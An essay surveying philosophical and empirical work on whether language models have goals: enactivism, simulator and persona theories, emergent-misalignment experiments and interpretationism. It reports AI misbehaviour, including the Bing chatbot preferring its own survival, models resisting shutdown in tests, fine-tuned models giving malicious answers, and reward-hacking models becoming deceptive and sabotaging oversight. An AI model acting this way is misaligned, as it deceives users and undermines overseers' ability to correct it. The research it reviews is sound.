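Heylighen (2026) argues in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* that feelings such as pain and fear signal how well an organism is maintaining itself. He concludes that a system that doesn't maintain itself has nothing at stake, so it has nothing to feel and no desires of its own. When a chatbot says it doesn't want to be switched off, he attributes this to its training data. He compares a language model to a hammer on a table, which does nothing until someone picks it up.

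Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, adds that people can copy software, reset it and restore it from a backup, but cannot restore a dead organism. It is hard to see what a running model could lose by being stopped if someone can restart it from exactly the same state.

A hammer is a poor comparison for an agent system, because the harness keeps calling the model long after the user has left. Heylighen also says that a model's memory is just a growing string of text from which nothing is ever deleted, but some harnesses do summarise and reorganise it. Constant activity can't be necessary for agency, since a bacterial spore may lie dormant for years. His argument about stakes is better, because present-day models do not produce or repair the chips they run on and do not need to succeed at their tasks to keep running.

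Jaeger takes the most sweeping position of these writers. He would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" and drop "AI agent". His main reason is that people always supply an algorithm's goals, through its instructions, its objective and its data. He concludes that a program either acts on behalf of a real agent or doesn't act at all.

He also argues from how computers are built. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. The enzymes that read its DNA are made by reading DNA, and they work only after folding in a way that the DNA doesn't specify. Finally, he says that organisms live in a "large world" of vague problems, where they have to work out what is relevant, while an algorithm's world consists entirely of well-defined data. He concludes that algorithms can't cope with ambiguity,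 and says there are no double-entendres in a system that only manipulates symbols. This part of his case now looks weak, because Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with him about agency, list explaining jokes among the things that language models can do.

To argue that goals come "from outside" is to confuse who first set a goal with whether anything depends on it for the system that pursues it. Only the second matters to the enactive argument. Suppose biologists design a bacterium to eat spilled oil. Its designers chose what it would seek, but it starves if it finds no oil, so by enactive standards it has a stake in the search. A nurse likewise works towards goals that a hospital assigned. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a genuine agent can take orders and make outside norms its own.

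In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make the related claim that current AI systems stay within "pre-programmed objectives". This describes language models poorly, because developers program the training objective but don't write goals into the weights.

### Agency without metabolism

Functionalists see no reason why metabolism should matter to agency. Barandiaran and Almendros present this view fairly before rejecting it. For example, a person who reads that it will rain, and knows that umbrellas keep people dry, takes one. A language model can draw the same inference from the same forecast, and if it controls a car, it can close the windows. They admit that if having a mind consists in using information about the world in this way, it is hard to deny that such a system is an agent.

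Proponents of this view object that functionalism attributes agency too readily, because not every output is an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not. A functionalist can explain this difference without appealing to self-maintenance, because the reaching depends on what the person wants and believes, while the wind's effect does not.

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks it is a mistake to look for a single line between agents and non-agents. His *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system has minimal goal-directedness if it aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them despite disturbances. Following Dennett, Dung says that a system "aims for" something if attributing the goal helps to predict or explain what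 it does, which is true of a chess program but not of a pocket calculator. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, also recommends thinking of agency in dimensions.

A bacterium has at least a little goal-directedness, can start moving without anyone prompting it (autonomy), and affects its surroundings directly (efficacy). But it can't plan, and some game-playing programs can, so neither is simply more of an agent than the other. Dung rated ChatGPT low on autonomy and efficacy because it waits for a prompt and produces only text, but he allowed that additions to a model could change this. An agent system that edits files and runs programs has much more efficacy than the chatbot he rated.

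Patrick Butlin makes the case for planning. In his view, as Dung reports it, a system needs a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that it has learned to do things because of what they lead to. Reinforcement learning can produce this. Suppose a program can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the game, or open a door, which gives no reward, and collect a reward of 10 behind it. Reinforcement learning trains the program to maximise its total reward, so it learns to open the door because of the 10 that follows. If it were trained to maximise only immediate reward, it would learn to take the 1. For Butlin, learning to act because of what comes next is enough for a minimal kind of agency.

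Developers now train language models in a similar way, by rewarding the result of a whole task, so a model can learn the early steps of a task on the same basis as opening the door. A particular model trained this way may or may not have learned to plan. Psychologists distinguish habitual control from goal-directed control. A habitual system stores only that opening the door tends to go well. A goal-directed system represents what is behind the door and how much that is worth, and uses this to decide what to do. If someone empties the room and tells both systems, the goal-directed one stops opening the door at once, while the habitual one continues until it learns from experience that this no longer goes well.

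Butlin says goal-directed systems even act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of what they do. Dung doesn't go that far. He thinks acting for reasons requires beliefs, and perhaps also the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

An enactivist can accept every fact in Butlin's example and still doubt that the program is an agent. If the developers had rewarded the program for leaving the door shut, it would have learned that just as readily and been no worse off, whereas a bacterium that started swimming into poison would die. This difference is real, but it concerns what happens to a system when it fails, and it doesn't show that the program wasn't trying to get through the door.

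### Companies, and machines that pay their way

Companies and states seem to pursue goals, and they aren't alive. This is a good objection to the view that agents must have a metabolism, but a weaker one to Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition allows for agents that aren't alive. A company also maintains itself in a loose sense, since it has to bring in money to pay its staff, replaces the people who leave, and closes if it fails. A better counterexample is an election campaign, which may work for a year towards a victory it doesn't need in order to survive, then close its offices the week after it wins. Enactivists can say that the goal really belongs to the staff, who are alive. They can say the same about an AI agent and its user, although the campaign's staff choose each step they take, while the user of an AI agent may not know what it is doing.

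Another reply is that engineers could build a machine that must maintain itself. They might give an agent system a bank account, let it earn money to pay for its own computing, and shut it down permanently when the balance reaches zero. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of genuine digital agency. Hossaini, of King's College London, thinks strong, biological-style agency could emerge in digital systems even if they aren't highly intelligent, though he says current systems pursue only goals that others assign.

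Jaeger is doubtful. He grants that researchers have long known how to simulate self-production with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. But he thinks such a simulation would always leave something out, and he expects any true artificial agent to come from a biology laboratory. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) has a similarly demanding requirement, a strong form of "mortal computation" in which the software cannot outlast its hardware. The agent with the bank account would fail this test, because someone could copy it to another machine before the money ran out. It would presumably meet a looser standard, such as the one under which a person's habits count as a self-maintaining network.

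### Pursuing a goal without a stake in it

Even if the enactivists are right that today's systems have no stakes of their own, these systems can still be good at pursuing the goals people give them. A homing missile follows an aircraft through its turns, even though it has nothing to gain by hitting the aircraft and destroys itself if it does. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of satellite navigation, which is somewhat goal-directed but has no drive to preserve itself.

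Barandiaran and Almendros ask near the end of their paper whether a system could complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency. They leave the question open. When they wrote, systems built on language models still scored far below people on tests of such work. These systems now complete many long tasks, so an enactivist who denies that they are agents has to accept that a system can do this without genuine agency.

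That answer weakens any argument that a system isn't dangerous because it has nothing at stake, including Heylighen's suggestion that aligning present-day AI is a much less severe problem than many people assume. *Agency from a causal perspective* also points out that an agent which doesn't persist can't coherently pursue a goal. So although enactivists derive goals from the need to persist, a system that starts with an assigned goal might come to preserve itself in order to achieve it. Belrose is certain that no AI could ever be conscious or matter morally, but sees nothing short of divine intervention that would stop AI from wiping out humanity and carrying on for billions of years.

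## The view that goals belong to the character, not the model

Some researchers think a language model trained on human writing learns to portray many different speakers, and that any goals in its output belong to the speaker it is portraying at that moment. On this view, the model is like an actor who plays a man bent on revenge without wanting revenge himself. If a coding agent seems to want a bug fixed, that desire belongs to the character, not the stored weights. This would also explain how a system with nothing to gain or lose can produce such purposeful text.

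### Guessing who is writing

Bender's objection was that training text contains only the form of language, without the intentions behind it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, answers that the people who wrote the text had beliefs and aims, and that these leave traces. Someone who writes "the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is" probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a model that takes this into account will predict the rest of the sentence better. An ideal prediction would weigh up all the possible authors:

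P(next token | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next token | author, text)

The sum runs over every author who might have written the text. The first factor is a guess at who is writing, which usually narrows as the text goes on. To predict this way, a model needs to track what sort of author the text suggests, but it doesn't need a list of authors.

Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels, each containing ten statements by a single author. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third, so it wasn't averaging the authors together. From the network's internal state at the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify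 the kind of author 98% of the time. If each token is one statement and the two sets don't overlap, that is about the best possible score, since an author who believes both sets will sometimes open with five statements from the same one. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for the first kind of author, the network wrote as that kind of author 89% of the time.

He also describes an experiment with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and the network wrote praise or complaints depending on the value they set for that neuron.

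Andreas doesn't conclude that such a network is an agent. The encyclopedia network as a whole doesn't have a consistent view of its tiny world, because one article contradicts the next. But it can be made to act like a particular author, and he thinks language models in such contexts have beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's planning software does. His two experiments support the claim about beliefs and attitudes better than the claim about goals, since nobody in the encyclopedia is trying to achieve anything.

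### The simulator and its characters

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, a writer who uses the name janus introduced the usual terms for this idea in the essay "Simulators". Janus thought that models like GPT were simulators, and called the characters in their text "simulacra". As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains, this differed from earlier writing on AI safety, which had expected advanced AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. In janus's view, a simulator relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to people, who always obey those laws but whose plans don't belong to them.

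Suppose a base model receives the openings of three documents. One is the record of a chess game between two club players, and the model supplies the moves for both sides. Both players are trying to win. If the record suggests that both are weak, a good prediction will include blunders, which a system trying to win would avoid.

Another example is a speech by a villain who means to burn down a city. The villain has a goal, and every sentence of the speech may serve it. But the model will just as readily go on to write a scene in which the hero stops him, if stories of this kind usually end that way.

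The last is a customer-service chat about a broken kettle, in which the customer wants a refund and the clerk wants to settle the complaint cheaply. The model will also write the customer's reply unless a program stops it at the end of the clerk's turn.

According to the simulator view, the two players, the villain, the customer and the clerk have goals, but the model has none, not even the goal of predicting well. A system with that goal might steer its stories towards dull, predictable text, but nothing in prediction training rewards such steering.

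Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use much of this vocabulary but think the comparison with an actor can mislead. An actor has usually studied a part in advance, whereas a language model hasn't settled who its character is. They compare it to someone playing twenty questions who never picks an object. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives yes-or-no answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the guesser gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object, which someone who had chosen one at the start wouldn't do.

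In the same way, the first lines of the kettle chat might fit a patient clerk, a bored one or a dishonest one, and each new line rules some of them out. Users can also push the character somewhere its developers didn't intend. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told one user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to the many characters in the training text who fear death, including the rogue computers of science fiction. They say that "it is role-play all the way down" and deny that a hidden self with its own agenda was speaking.

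This view makes predictions about a chatbot's false answers. If the chatbot is making something up, its answer should vary when the user regenerates it. If its character is honest but misinformed, the answer should stay much the same. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as the champions. A character who is lying may also be consistent, but it has to tell different people different things. A chatbot playing a crooked car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can detect the lies by comparing the answers.

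The twenty-questions comparison fits today's systems less well. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, and reasoning models now write at length before they answer. If the harness keeps that text, the object chosen in the first round constrains every later answer. An agent system can commit to a goal in the same way by keeping its plan in a file.

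### How one character becomes the default

A base model will play a clerk or a villain, depending on the text it is given. Developers of the first chatbots used this to get helpful replies, by putting sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Further training then made that character the default. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, quotes Scott Alexander's January 2023 summary: "If you punish it for simulating bad characters, it will start simulating good characters." Eventually the model plays only the helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

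Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this into a general account of systems like Claude, which their employer Anthropic makes. They claim that later training mainly refines the model's picture of its default character, which they call "the Assistant", and doesn't build a new kind of agent. They think it makes sense to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as it does for a character in a novel, even if it would be a mistake to attribute them to the network. To predict the effect of training on a particular answer to a request, they ask what sort of person would give that answer. The training should make the Assistant more like that person.

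Some of the evidence for this view comes from traits that developers had no reason to train. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for the public, Claude once promised Anthropic's staff that it would deliver their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. In another case, researchers introduced the idea of a secret goal by starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing it, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training rewarded an interest in paperclips. But paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, so they are a plausible way to continue text about an AI's secret goal. Marks and colleagues also report work by Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The pattern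 already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) worries more about how little developers decided about this character. When they first asked models to portray a helpful AI assistant, the training text contained no such assistants to imitate. In replies to readers, nostalgebraist traces most of the character's traits to early choices by developers, some perhaps thoughtless, or to how models filled in what nobody had specified. Later models were then trained on text about earlier ones. In another reply, janus imagines models that have been trained on text about the Bing chatbot and start to behave like it whenever they act as chatbots.

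Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees with most of the essay but expects later training to outweigh influences of this kind. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replies that people are much the same. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work out the details later. That seems right, but a child also has hunger and fears that don't depend on any description. If a model has no goals beyond those of its character, in a situation its training never covered there may be no fact about what it wants until it writes something, just as there was no object in the game of twenty questions.

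### Bad code and bad characters

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which narrow training changed a model's behaviour much more broadly than anyone intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

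Training on flawed code seems to lead to talk of ruling the world because the model in effect infers what kind of person writes such code. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model starts out treating an honest coder as 1,000 times more likely than a malicious one, and that a malicious coder slips in flaws 50 times as often. One flawed answer cuts the odds to 20 to 1 in the honest coder's favour. A second makes the malicious coder more likely, by 2.5 to 1, and the training set contains thousands more. If the user has asked for flawed code, both coders would supply it, so the odds barely move. This would explain the result with the teaching examples. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. They think it is somewhat too strong to treat training as literally an update of this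 sort, but they find the idea a useful guide.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct and incorrect answers. They then gave the retrained models 44 unrelated prompts, and counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on incorrect answers produced misaligned replies in every subject, while training on correct answers didn't. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

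Wang and colleagues also examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most during the bad training, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Marks and colleagues note that it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. When Wang and colleagues increased the feature's activity in the original GPT-4o, the model began giving malicious answers, and when they reduced it in the retrained models, those models gave far fewer. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the effect of training on insecure code.

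Wang and colleagues got a similar result from reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model received only a score for each wrong answer and never saw one to copy. A score carries little information, so they suspect that the training drew on something already in the model. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found comparable features in four open models. Increasing a single feature in an aligned model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

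Wang and colleagues found good evidence against the simple form of a rival explanation, which is that bad training only wears away the safety training and exposes nasty behavior that was already there. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored only 7% for misalignment at the start, mostly in a few narrow areas, but training it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version after the same training.

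The results are less clear outside these constructed datasets. Data written by people produced broad misalignment only if the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, though they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A feature that responds to villains' speech may represent a tone or a trait rather than a whole character. The experiments show convincingly that models learn groups of behaviours that go together in human characters. They provide less evidence about goals, because most of the tests were single replies to questions, which don't show whether a model would try another approach if its first attempt failed.

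### A clerk who can move money

Suppose the kettle company now connects its clerk to a payment system. When the clerk writes the command for a £40 refund, £40 leaves the company's account. Shanahan and colleagues raise this problem themselves, saying that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money, that person will get little comfort from hearing that the chatbot was only playing a role. They think that once role play has effects like this, the distinction between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot".

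We call Hamlet's goal fictional partly because his sword never hurts the actor who plays Claudius. But if a clerk played by a language model fails at its first attempt to issue a refund and keeps trying other routes until the money arrives, its behaviour is organised around an outcome in the real world, which is a goal in the broad sense. A defender of the character view can accept this and still say that the goal belongs to the clerk, since the same weights would pursue something else if given another character description. Attributing the goal to the clerk clarifies whose goal it is and how someone might change it, but doesn't make it harmless. This matters when people explain alarming test results as role play.

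### Goals that no character has

Reinforcement learning raises a harder objection. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess better than any human without seeing any human games. They had no characters to draw on, so whatever goal-directedness they have must come from the training. Long reinforcement learning might also make a language model itself goal-directed. Shanahan and colleagues, who were writing mainly about base models, said that the distinction between simulator and character might begin to break down after such training.

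Marks and colleagues describe how this could happen without any character changing its mind. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character is likely to hold the user's attention. The system as a whole would then work towards keeping users talking, even though none of the characters wants that. In another of their examples, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice as a liar, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know, so someone who examined only the characters' intentions would miss that the system was deceiving the user.

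Marks and colleagues still expect most of a system's goal-directed behaviour to come from characters, because reusing an ability is easier than learning one from scratch. They compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers. The evidence on how much later training adds is mixed. One study found that under 1% of the features in a trained model were new, while another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities the base model lacked. Marks and colleagues describe an intuition that their account predicted behaviour no worse after 2025, a year in which developers greatly increased this training. But they expect even more training to leave more room for goals without characters.

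One reader of *the void* points to a possible sign of such goals. When asked, the assistant says it would not resist being shut down, but models have sometimes resisted in tests. Training may have produced something other than the intended character, or a character who, like many people, is wrong about how it would behave.

### Is there something behind the mask?

A popular cartoon shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a smiling mask that represents the friendly assistant. The cartoon suggests that we are really dealing with the monster, and that its goals may be quite different from the assistant's.

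In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Colin Fraser writes, "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real." The Shoggoth is a monster that stands for the model. In Fraser's account, a user who chats with Claude is co-writing a story with the model, which supplies Claude's lines. He says the model wants only to produce text likely to please the people who rate it, if "want" is even the right word.

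*Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* (Robert_AIZI, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the idea of a monster behind the model's characters to a shell game, in which the victim keeps guessing which shell hides the ball after the swindler has removed it. A language model may likewise have nothing behind its characters, and a monster would be one more character for it to play. Robert_AIZI imagines a model that becomes a benevolent ruler if the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, and turns the world into paperclips if the number is odd. It seems pointless to ask which of these the model itself wants. To show that the model has a goal of its own, someone would have to find one that it pursues whichever character it plays.

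Some readers replied that the shoggoth was meant to be the process that does the predicting, not a character. One of them imagined an agent that loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws. Someone could arrange the balls to simulate a would-be conqueror, or a person who only wants a pint of chocolate ice cream, but the agent moving them would have the same goal in both cases. The example assumes what it needs to show, because it starts with an agent that loves something, while real balls follow Newton's laws without anything wanting them to.

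Another reader argued that the comparison with physics fails because physics works out every detail, whereas a language model has limited resources and must judge which parts of a scene matter. Whatever makes those judgements must be at least as capable as the cleverest character it can portray. If the characters became generally intelligent, it would too, and its habits might then turn into goals, which it could pursue by controlling the characters. This is a reason to worry about future models, but a system can pick out what matters in a scene without having a goal, as a camera's autofocus does.

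Both sides can agree that the network predicts well. *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, another LessWrong post, holds that calling the network a next-token predictor describes it better than calling it a monster or an alien actress. But "its goal is to predict the next token" can mean two things. It may mean only that the network's behaviour has this effect, or that the network represents a target, compares it with what it perceives and chooses accordingly. Only the second would mean there is an agent behind the mask, and we can't infer it from the training objective. Fraser makes a similar leap when he infers what the model wants from what raters rewarded in later training.

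Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model treated the words as part of a programmer's file and completed the file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. This counts against the view that the model has steady goals of its own, separate from the character's, since those goals should have shown up outside the chat as well.

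The second observation is harder to explain on the pure simulator view. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get an easy problem about dice if a coin came up heads, and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds.

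How a coin lands in a user's story should not depend on what the Assistant likes. Marks and colleagues think the model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. On the first explanation, the model does have preferences of its own, but they closely resemble the Assistant's.

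## The view that a system has goals if goals explain what it does

In the coin-toss test, the easiest way to predict what Claude Sonnet 4.5 would write was to suppose that it prefers some tasks to others. Some philosophers think that being predictable in this way is all there is to having a preference. On their view, a system has goals if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well enough, regardless of what it is made of, how it came about or whether it has anything to lose.

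### Three ways to predict a machine

The idea comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Suppose someone wants to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, she works it out from the voltages in the circuits, which is possible in principle but not in practice. From the design stance, she assumes the computer works as its designers intended and follows the steps of the program. From the intentional stance, she supposes that the computer wants to win and can tell where the pieces are. She then predicts that it will take an undefended queen, and she is usually right, even if she knows nothing about how it works inside.

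Interpretationism turns this method of prediction into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many circumstances) and how easily someone can derive predictions from it. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use but has no power, because we can't tell in advance when an apple will want to fall. The hypothesis that a friend wants coffee is also easy to use, but it has much more power. It predicts that she'll buy a cup, that she won't want a fourth, and that she may well be back tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to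 predict when she'll next want coffee.

People can be wrong about which explanation is good. Someone might talk to ELIZA, the early chatbot, for an hour and come away sure that it had wishes. Lederman and Mahowald say this person would be mistaken, because treating ELIZA as a table of stock replies better predicts its behaviour, including its blunders. Interpretationism therefore doesn't simply endorse our tendency to see minds in fluent text. *the intentional stance llms edition*, a LessWrong post, argues for taking the intentional stance towards language models on the grounds that their output is in practice indistinguishable from a person's. This is a worse reason, because a good imitation would give the same impression.

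Lederman and Mahowald think the opposite is true of a modern model. Suppose a user writes that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is likely to be true of Lu. The model answers that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Explaining this by the training data and the weights would be correct, but no one could use that explanation to predict the next answer. The hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a history professor is much easier to use and still mostly accurate. Attributing beliefs to the model even helps when it makes something up. If the model writes, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

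A system can have beliefs and desires even if they don't explain everything it does. We explain people's shivering and slips of the tongue by biology, and no one concludes from this that people have no desires. But if a model contradicted itself on every question, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

On this view, a system can have goals without being conscious or very intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many theories spiders and fish have desires too.

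### New names for new things

People who deny that models have beliefs and desires need another explanation of what models do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. A library has no opinions about books and no wish to help readers, unlike a librarian. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this position "bibliotechnism", which they first defend and then argue against.

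The obvious objection is that models write sentences that nobody has written before. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy descends from something a person wrote. But a new sentence isn't a copy of anything. Lederman and Mahowald answer with a simple program that swaps each name in a sentence for another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Its words get their meaning from earlier uses, and its structure comes from the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think language models do something similar on a larger scale. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on.

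New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet nobody in the training data had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. No earlier text can have fixed what those names refer to, because the picture didn't exist until the model drew it.

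If the names do refer, and the model has no intentions, some person must supply the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

- **The people who rated answers during training.** But they expect that base models, which have had no such training, could do the task well enough too.
- **The developers.** The makers of a thermometer intend its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones that no one has ever thought about. But one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second produced meaningful names.
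- **The user who wrote the prompt.** But a program that generates prompts at random might produce the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** But if a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and gave it only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

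On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If GPT-4 intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, that fully explains why the name refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the example gives some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) also accept that meaning requires intentions, but they argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models can't plausibly have the right ones, so their output has no literal meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead defends the view that meaning comes from the designers. This view seems stronger than Lederman and Mahowald allow. Astronomers' software could automatically label each new asteroid, and the label would refer to the asteroid without anyone crediting the software with an intention. Lederman and Mahowald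 would have to reply that the software was built to assign labels, whereas nobody built GPT-4 to rename Robespierre. But developers did build GPT-4 to carry out whatever requests people make, and that purpose may be general enough to include renaming Robespierre.

Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a compromise view, in which most of a model's text is meaningful but the names it invents aren't. Even if their argument succeeds, an intention to use a name in a certain way is a very small goal that might last only for a paragraph.

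### Goals inside the system

Critics think interpretationists are wrong to ignore what produces a system's behaviour. According to representationalism, a system wants something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing and helps cause its behaviour in the right way. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test language models against both theories. They argue that models have internal states that represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because those also require stable dispositions to act.

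Goldstein and Levinstein take some of their evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, the older of two ChatGPT models offered more as proposer if it had already played the responder. The newer one asked for less as responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to reason about other players, but it could equally be a sign of instability. A player who only wants money has no reason to change an offer after switching roles, unless it learned something in the first round about how people respond.

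Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more impressive. Such an agent splits a large task into parts, writes a plan, edits several files, runs the tests and changes the plan when something fails. An interpretationist would naturally say that it has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out the current plan. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate because the user supplies the goal and because many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. They also cite Millière's argument that training gives models a shallow patchwork of tendencies, with no clear priorities among them. This last worry is the most serious, because the first two can also apply to people, who can sincerely pursue a goal that someone else assigned or one that lasts only an afternoon.

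It is also part of what they call potentially the most serious threat to the whole idea, which is that a slight change in the wording of a prompt can greatly alter a model's behaviour. One reply they suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent. The instance that plays chess has no goals involving poetry, but its moves make sense as attempts to win. This fits the virtual instances that Beckmann and Butlin favour. Their other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour, and that a model which gives inconsistent answers is sometimes saying things it doesn't believe. But almost any answer might please somebody, so the goal of pleasing the user explains something only if we can also use it to predict which answers the model won't give.

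Researchers can record and alter every number inside a language model, which they can't do with a brain, so Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for representationalists as research continues. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers should begin with behaviour, and that looking inside isn't enough. That seems right at least for desires. A pattern of activity that represents passing tests could be a desire, a prediction or a fear, and researchers have to see what the system does when the pattern changes to find out which.

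### The mouse and the moved cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns Dennett's idea into an experiment. It defines agents as systems that would change their way of acting if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if its customers cared more about cost. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't trying to stop the water, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

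In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so the mouse goes right. The experimenter now moves the cheese, so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays put and the ice gets so bad that it slips the wrong way 75% of the time. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do neither.

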